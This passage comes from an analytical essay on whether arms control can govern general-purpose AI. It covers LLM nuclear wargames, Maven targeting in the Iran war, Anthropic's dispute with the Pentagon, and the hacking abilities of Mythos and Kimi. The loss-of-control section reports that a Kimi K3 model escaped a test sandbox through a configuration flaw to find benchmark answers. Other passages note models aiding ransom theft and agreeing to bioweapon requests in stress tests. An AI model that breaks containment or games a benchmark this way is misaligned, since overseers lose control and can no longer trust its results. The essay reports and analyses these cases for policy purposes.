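Perimeter became public knowledge only in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. AI inside a command system would be at least as hard to detect, since it is software on computers that governments guard more closely than almost anything else. To confirm that a human makes the launch decision, inspectors would have to study the code, the communication links and the launch procedures. An enemy would need the same knowledge to stop a country from retaliating. The problem that Coe and Vaynman describe,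 in which inspections expose a state to attack, is therefore about as severe here as it can be. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that agreements to restrict AI are difficult to verify and recommends that states limit themselves.

States may well keep a promise to leave AI out of nuclear launch decisions, even though rivals would have almost no chance of noticing if they broke it. As with autonomous drones, the less likely a rival is to notice cheating, the more a deal without inspections has to be worth to each side. A near-zero chance of detection would normally rule out a deal. But most leaders have no reason to cheat, because they gain nothing from handing the launch decision to a machine. They would lose the power to refuse, and a fault could start a war that destroyed their own country.

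The argument is weaker for a government that fears a sudden strike on its leaders, as the Soviet Union did. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep to the rule, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a rival may see a use in cheating even when others do not.

### When the adviser is a language model

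Even a state that keeps its promise could ask a general-purpose model for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, tested how such models reason in a nuclear crisis. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

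On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and privately chose what it actually did. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, with no numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the affected side knew.

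At least one side made nuclear threats or raised its nuclear alert in every game. The table shows how often each model went further. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against a copy of itself, so 7% is one appearance.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
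| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's cases to simulated accidents that escalated its already extreme choices to all-out war, although in some footnotes he describes one or both as the model's own choice. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Their mildest action was returning to the starting position, which they did in 6.9% of moves.

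For anyone seeking advice from a model, the effect of deadlines is more worrying than the averages. In games with no stated time limit, GPT-5.2 was passive, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. A president who asked for options "before the missiles land" might get very different advice from one who did not mention a deadline.

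The models also misjudged their opponents at critical moments. Gemini identified the possibility that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted restraint and lost the game that turn. A model used as an adviser could similarly give a leader a well-argued forecast that was badly wrong.

Payne's results better support the conclusion that the framing of a crisis can change a model's behaviour a great deal, an effect a leader could easily overlook, than any estimate of how likely a model in real use is to recommend a nuclear strike. The models played leaders rather than advising them. They were also playing to win, in roles based loosely on the Cold War, including one risk-taking leader. No humans played the same games for comparison, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly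 more aggressive than national security experts. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios. The developers have since replaced all three models.

A narrow rule banning general-purpose models from official nuclear advice could deal with some of this. It would be hard to enforce, because a staff officer with ten minutes to write a briefing could ask a chatbot and pass off the answer as their own.

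### Nuclear danger from outside the command system

General AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it had no role in the launch chain. Rendall and colleagues review fears that advanced AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Either would threaten a country's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence devised them. But a government that believed, even wrongly, that its missiles would soon be useless might be quicker to fire them in a crisis.

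They also expect a race to AGI to encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, because leaders would have less time to think and would be unsure who was ahead. If so, states are most likely to keep their promise of human control while general AI advances slowly enough that leaders see no advantage in breaking it.

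## General-purpose models in military targeting: Maven and Anthropic's contract limits

Payne's experiment used simulated wars, but a general-purpose model has reportedly helped choose targets in a real one. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the software company Palantir. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the system included Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. The day before the attack, President Trump had ordered the government to stop using Claude because Anthropic would not let the armed forces use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

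### From sensor data to a proposed target

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it a kill chain. These steps used to involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and weapons crews. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, Maven now dominates targeting decisions from the first intelligence inputs to the later reviews, and work that took hours now takes minutes.

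In Iran, Maven took in radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. NDTV counts more than 150 inputs. Software identifies objects in the images, and the system combines them with existing military records, such as the recorded purpose of a building, then proposes and ranks targets. Staff review the proposals, a commander approves or rejects them, and a crew fires the weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

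Maven's object-recognition software has had a poor record. Military Times reports that Pentagon data published in 2024 put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old for this field, and the current version may do much better.

An image classifier only classifies images, while a language model can also read reports and intercepted messages, compare them, and answer an officer's question in ordinary language. It can also carry out tasks if the military connects it to other software. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. "Suggested" might mean that the model found sites in raw intelligence, or only that it sorted a list officers already had, which would be much less consequential.

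Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition because a human approves each attack. That approval is part of how the army has set up the system, and the model would work without it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit notes that an army could deploy Claude to identify a target, decide that it meets the criteria for attack, and launch a strike. An army could therefore turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon by removing the approval step, without retraining the model. It could also keep the step but give the human almost no time to decide.

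### How much time a reviewer gets

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. By the White House's count, the total passed 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

If $n$ people each work $h$ hours and share $N$ targets equally, with one person looking at each, the time per target is

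$$t=\frac{nh}{N}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 targets. The staffing figures are assumptions, apart from NDTV's report that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.

| Who reviews | Hours each | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| One commander, without a break | 24 | 86 seconds |
| One civilian-harm specialist | 12 | 43 seconds |
| Ten civilian-harm specialists | 12 | 7 minutes |
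| Fifty reviewers of any kind | 12 | 36 minutes |
| Ten specialists during the two weeks before | 168 | 1 hour 41 minutes |

The last row matters because some of the first day's targets had been identified earlier. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. Lawyers check the list, and reviewers look at it again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The figure of 1,000 targets in a day therefore doesn't prove that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds, though careful review on the day itself would have required a large staff.

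Speed also multiplies mistakes that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that one target in 200 is a civilian building that old records list as military. Striking 100 targets a day would produce one such mistake every two days on average, and striking 1,000 would produce five a day. To keep wrongful strikes at the lower rate, reviewers would have to catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, probably with less time for each target. Lawfare makes the general point that AI lets each operator engage more targets and spreads the effects of bad data faster.

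### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and the main US targeting database still listed the school as part of that base.

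The mistake was visible in commercial satellite images, which showed walls and separate entrances by 2017 and a football pitch and painted walls by 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command then drew up coordinates from the old classification without checking it against current imagery. The *New York Times* reported that they had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This does not quite fit the other accounts, since images from 2019 should have shown the school.

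Bloomberg's sources, more than two dozen current and former officials, blamed a combination of the old intelligence, the rush to finish the target list, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. Some officers had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Palantir has since reportedly changed Maven to recheck the intelligence behind a target.

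Semafor's military sources blame people. They argue that officers select a fixed, long-known compound as a target in advance, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. This is good reason to doubt that an algorithm picked out the school. It answers the complaint about reliance less well, because an officer who trusts the software to catch old data may check less carefully, no matter who chose the target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement.

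More time might not have helped either, because a reviewer with two hours and the old file could still have missed the school playground. With a current photograph, a reviewer could have recognised it even in 43 seconds. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site before the strike, and the rules did not require one to.

Nobody has established what Claude contributed to the strike, if anything. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had any role. A UN investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime and that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In October, officials planned to withhold its report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to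 The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied at Minab, because people approved the target and set the coordinates. A rule that did apply would have to set standards for the human check, such as recent imagery, a minimum review time or a specialist's signature. An army could fairly easily follow such a rule and record its compliance, but a rival could hardly verify the records. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty used neutron detectors to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. AI has no comparable physical signal, and an officer who studies a target leaves much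 the same evidence as one who waits and then clicks "approve".

A language model might also be useful for rechecking old intelligence. It could have matched the analyst's note to the target, provided someone had connected the two systems. A ban on general-purpose models in targeting would give up that safeguard. But the evidence that AI has protected civilians so far is poor. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found nothing to support claims that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after a military adopts a new system does not prove that the system caused the rise, but those who claim it saves lives still have to provide evidence.

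### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

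Anthropic's usage policy for the department was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

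Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. Better models could remove that objection, so this limit is less permanent than most arms control. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. Neither limit covered decision support. Even if Claude helped rank the targets in Iran, that alone would not have broken the ban on autonomous warfare, because humans approved the strikes.

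Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but demanded that it agree to all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits. Lin observed that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger, while the second treats it as essential to national security.

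Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. But on 4 March the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

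As the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department was "safety theater", which is a competitor's opinion of the contract. In January, Hegseth had already instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. By its terms, that instruction applies equally to Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Some OpenAI and Google employees evidently shared those concerns, because they filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

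### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because the government had relied on two different laws.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
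| Result | Designation and wider sanctions unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain lawful |

The Washington judges upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law concerns what a supplier does, regardless of its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also said they did not disagree with the California decision. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

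On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

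The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The monitoring built into the government version cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the risk scores it records. The Washington majority replied that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

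Both descriptions can be true. Anthropic cannot change a model already in service, but it could train the next one to refuse certain tasks. The department limits this danger by testing each new model before using it, and it could keep the old one. But tests can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, which are common in war. The majority also pointed to cases in which Claude had refused tasks from government users. In California, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited a case involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial version, so the case is weak evidence about the model the military had.

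### A contract as a form of arms control

A supplier's contract has advantages over a treaty. Diplomats in Geneva took 12 years to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, and they still have no binding rule. Anthropic's limits were in force from the start of its work for the department, and the two sides exchanged many drafts in the three months from early December. A contract can also name a particular model and use, and the people who write it know the model's weaknesses better than diplomats do. Short phrases such as "lethal autonomous warfare" still leave borderline cases, but two parties can settle those more easily than 128 states can.

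Checking compliance is much harder. The public knows little about how the military uses Claude on classified networks, and Anthropic may not know much more. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked a software vendor about Claude's part in a military operation. Michael cited the question as evidence that the company was a risk, although Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Suppliers will probably ask fewer questions if asking can help justify a sanction against them.

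The limits also bind only the company that sets them. If the department can choose among four comparable suppliers, a limit works only if all four insist on it. If each independently had a one-in-two chance of insisting, the chance that all four would is one in 16. The real odds are probably worse, because each company that leaves makes the contract more valuable to the others, and because they have all seen what happened to Anthropic. Foreign armies can avoid the limits by using a model with public weights, as Chinese military researchers have done with DeepSeek.

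Training a limit into the model would solve part of the monitoring problem, since the model would refuse whether or not anyone was watching. Anthropic already does this for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. But under the Washington ruling, training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority required no bad motive. Seventeen former officials warned in a brief that companies cannot promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

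That warning extends beyond weapons, because a refusal trained into a general-purpose model is a limit on general AI, even if it is meant to enforce a rule about one military use. If the ruling stands, a company that wants defence contracts has a reason to keep such limits out of its models, or at least out of the versions it sells to the government. The effect may be modest, because the ruling concerns only what the government buys, and most of Anthropic's restrictions have caused no dispute.

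### Who should set the limits

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Department of Defense argues that it must decide which tasks are safe for its AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Another chief executive might use the same power to impose limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate.

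The department also had a practical complaint. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him that officers would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Anthropic apparently meant this as a concession, since the policy otherwise allowed no exceptions. It would be a bad arrangement for a commander under missile attack, and the department was right to object.

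The argument from democracy is a good reason for elected authorities to write the rules, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier for having its own. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Declining to sell a service does not give a company control of the army. The standard of "all lawful uses" also gives little guidance on where the limits should be if the law itself sets few. The United States has opposed binding international rules on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up. Congress could answer both objections by passing its own limits, which would bind every supplier.

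Until it does, suppliers' limits will matter only if several companies hold to the same ones. But if every leading company refused the same use, the government would have no other vendor, and Hegseth's complaint about a corporate veto would be much more accurate.

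## Hacking ability from general training: the Claude Mythos models

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how a military may use a finished model. On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not sell to the general public because the model was too good at breaking into software. A treaty on autonomous weapons or nuclear launch would not have applied to Mythos Preview, because it is a general-purpose model and not a weapon.

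### A restricted release, then a wider one

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

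Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders use the model first. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it launched Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking, and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Safeguards on Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic judged the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer requests blocked.

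All these measures restrict who can use the model and for what. The hacking ability remains in the model, so the measures offer no protection if someone steals a copy or a rival trains an equally capable model.

### How big the jump was

Some people suspected that the claims about Mythos were marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one sceptic who found the claims overhyped, partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence.

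Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means writing code that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access. An attacker needs to do both. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who saw no difference between the two models had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

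The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several other AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, but its results suggest that the totals may overstate the gain.

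### General skill or security training?

Anthropic credits Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at reasoning and at carrying out long coding tasks by itself, rather than to special training. If the ability came from special training, a rule could target that training and leave general AI alone. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old, so the improvement was not limited to hacking. That fits Anthropic's explanation, as does the fact that finding a flaw mostly requires reading code closely. But a developer's account of its own model is weaker evidence than a comparison between two versions of a model, only one of them trained on security material.

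The Chinese company Moonshot published such a comparison in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed hacking ability rose steadily with further training. Moonshot traced the rise to security content scattered through general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, but the security tasks don't fit that conclusion very well, since somebody had included them.

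Moonshot then removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Its test gives a model the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to exploit it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3%.

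Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more training on top. That extra training therefore raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the security material gave back 9.5 of them, or a sixth. Three attempts per task make the cut look smaller than it was, however. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the share of tasks solved is

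$$1-(1-p)^3$$

Scores of 90.5%, 81% and 33.3% then correspond to success rates of about 54%, 43% and 13% on a single attempt, so the removal erased a little over a quarter of the gain. These estimates are rough because some tasks are harder than others. K3.1 Pro also inherited any security knowledge K3 already had, so a model built without such material from the start might be much weaker. Still, most of the improvement remained after the removal on either measure.

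Public test results are another way to see how closely hacking ability follows general coding skill. The scores below appear in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The first two tests measure coding, and the last two measure the ability to exploit known flaws.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Program Bench | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
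|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 50.0 | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 65.0 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 53.5 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 31.5 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 19.0 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench but is well behind it on both hacking tests, which might mean the removal worked. But it is also far behind on Program Bench, so it may just be a weaker programmer. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is better evidence that coding and hacking skill can vary separately. It scored lower than K3.1 Pro on both coding tests but beat it on Moonshot's own hacking test, with 85.7%.

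Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) points the other way. The security firm found that K3 trailed the best closed models more in keeping a long operation coherent and adapting to setbacks than in security knowledge. Customers pay for those same skills in ordinary software work, so a developer can hardly remove them. The evidence as a whole suggests that general training supplies most of the ability and that security material supplies a smaller but real part.

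### Can a developer cut the skill out?

Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. By that standard the removal did some good, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test and the released one did not. But the released model is still dangerous, since it exploits four-fifths of the flaws in a difficult test.

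Moonshot also published the weights in early November, so anyone with the means can train the model on security material again. The files take up 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 when compressed, which is too much for a home computer but manageable for a government or a well-funded criminal group. The cut also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that is rarely reviewed for security, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is presumably worse at confirming them.

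A narrow rule on hacking tools would be hard to define. In mid-October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find vulnerabilities. A programmer who asks a general-purpose model to look for bugs is using it as such a tool. Regulators could treat every strong coding model as a controlled product, which would in effect limit general AI, or they could exempt general models and leave the ones best at hacking unregulated.

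### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement on OpenAI's website, the companies trace the weaknesses to the underlying mathematics. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, built to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. The companies told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods. They now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

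Neither company describes this as military work. Both test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and this time the tests produced knowledge that any intelligence agency would want. Depending on which algorithms are affected, a government with a working attack might secretly read its rivals' messages, including old ones it had recorded. A weapons inspector would have nothing to look for, because a mathematical method fits into a short file and looks the same in a university as in a spy agency.

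The weaknesses have always existed, so other laboratories may find them too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' statement cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument if rivals are close to making them, but it also suits companies that want to continue their research.

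### What two perfect bans would leave

If every state obeyed bans on autonomous weapons and automated nuclear launch, a human would select every target and a leader would have to decide on any nuclear launch. The bans would still allow an army to use a model like Claude to propose targets, as the United States reportedly did in Iran, because people approve those strikes. At least five larger dangers would also remain.

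The best-documented example is cyberattack. A model that can find flaws, exploit them and move through a network could help steal data or shut down a hospital, but it would not be an autonomous weapon in the sense used in the Geneva talks. Criminals already use models for some of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes a criminal who used Claude in 2025 to choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. States use models for cyberattacks too. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox notes that the *International AI Safety Report* described largely hypothetical cyber risks in 2025 but real incidents in 2026, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

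Tests show how quickly the ability is growing. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Mythos Preview significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The journalist Quinn pointed out that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. By December there was much less reason for that doubt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened test network in every completed run, although the network's builders had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

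However, the network had no human defenders, the testers had turned off the models' safeguards and one standard Windows protection, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's cybersecurity agency warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. These are good reasons not to expect widespread bank break-ins in the next month, but weaker reasons for long-term calm, because models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in this test within one generation.

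Safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse. In a test by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. AISI has put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A general-purpose model could also help someone make a biological weapon by supplying knowledge and advice that would otherwise take years of training to acquire. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from making such weapons, but it does not restrict what a model may tell anyone who asks. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily cooperated with requests to design bioweapons.

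That shows willingness more than competence. Both companies stressed that these were artificial stress tests. A model's answer may be wrong or no better than a textbook, and someone following it would still need materials and practical laboratory skill. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may refuse more and know more. K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored 80.6 on the biology test BioMysteryBench, against 81.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, so it is much closer to the leaders there than on hacking. The test doesn't directly measure knowledge of weapons, but the scores are a reason to doubt that closed models will keep a monopoly on advanced biological knowledge.

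### Loss of control and faster AI research

An AI agent may pursue the goal it was given in ways that its operators did not permit, and hacking skill makes this behavior harder to contain. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that K3 escaped a closed test environment through a configuration flaw and reached the internet. According to Constantin, it was seeking the answers to a benchmark. The incident caused no direct harm.

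This incident was probably no more than a model cutting a corner in a badly secured test, which is a long way from resisting human control. That is less reassuring about later incidents. AISI built its hardened network with a security company, and Britain's cybersecurity agency helped review the design, but they still left an error that the models found and used. Ordinary companies will make more such mistakes than specialists do.

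AI that speeds up AI research would leave governments less time to deal with other dangers. If models do more of the work of building their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Mythos Preview, and discusses whether a faster trend has begun.

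Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after allowing for the model's larger size and the time that had passed. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* adds that Mythos was the first of a group of models trained on a new generation of chips, which fits that explanation. Even a sudden jump would not show that AI did the research behind it. PostTrain Bench is a more direct measure because it has AI agents try to improve another model by training it. Claude Fable 5.1 leads IT之家's list with 44.6, so models can do part of this work, but the score doesn't measure how much time they would save a laboratory.

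### Concentration of power

If a few companies have the strongest models, they and the governments they work with decide who benefits from them. Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) calls Project Glasswing a departure from how companies had released leading models. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that the project limited Mythos to a few major technology companies. The cryptography findings are a more striking example, because two companies and one government now share a secret about systems used worldwide.

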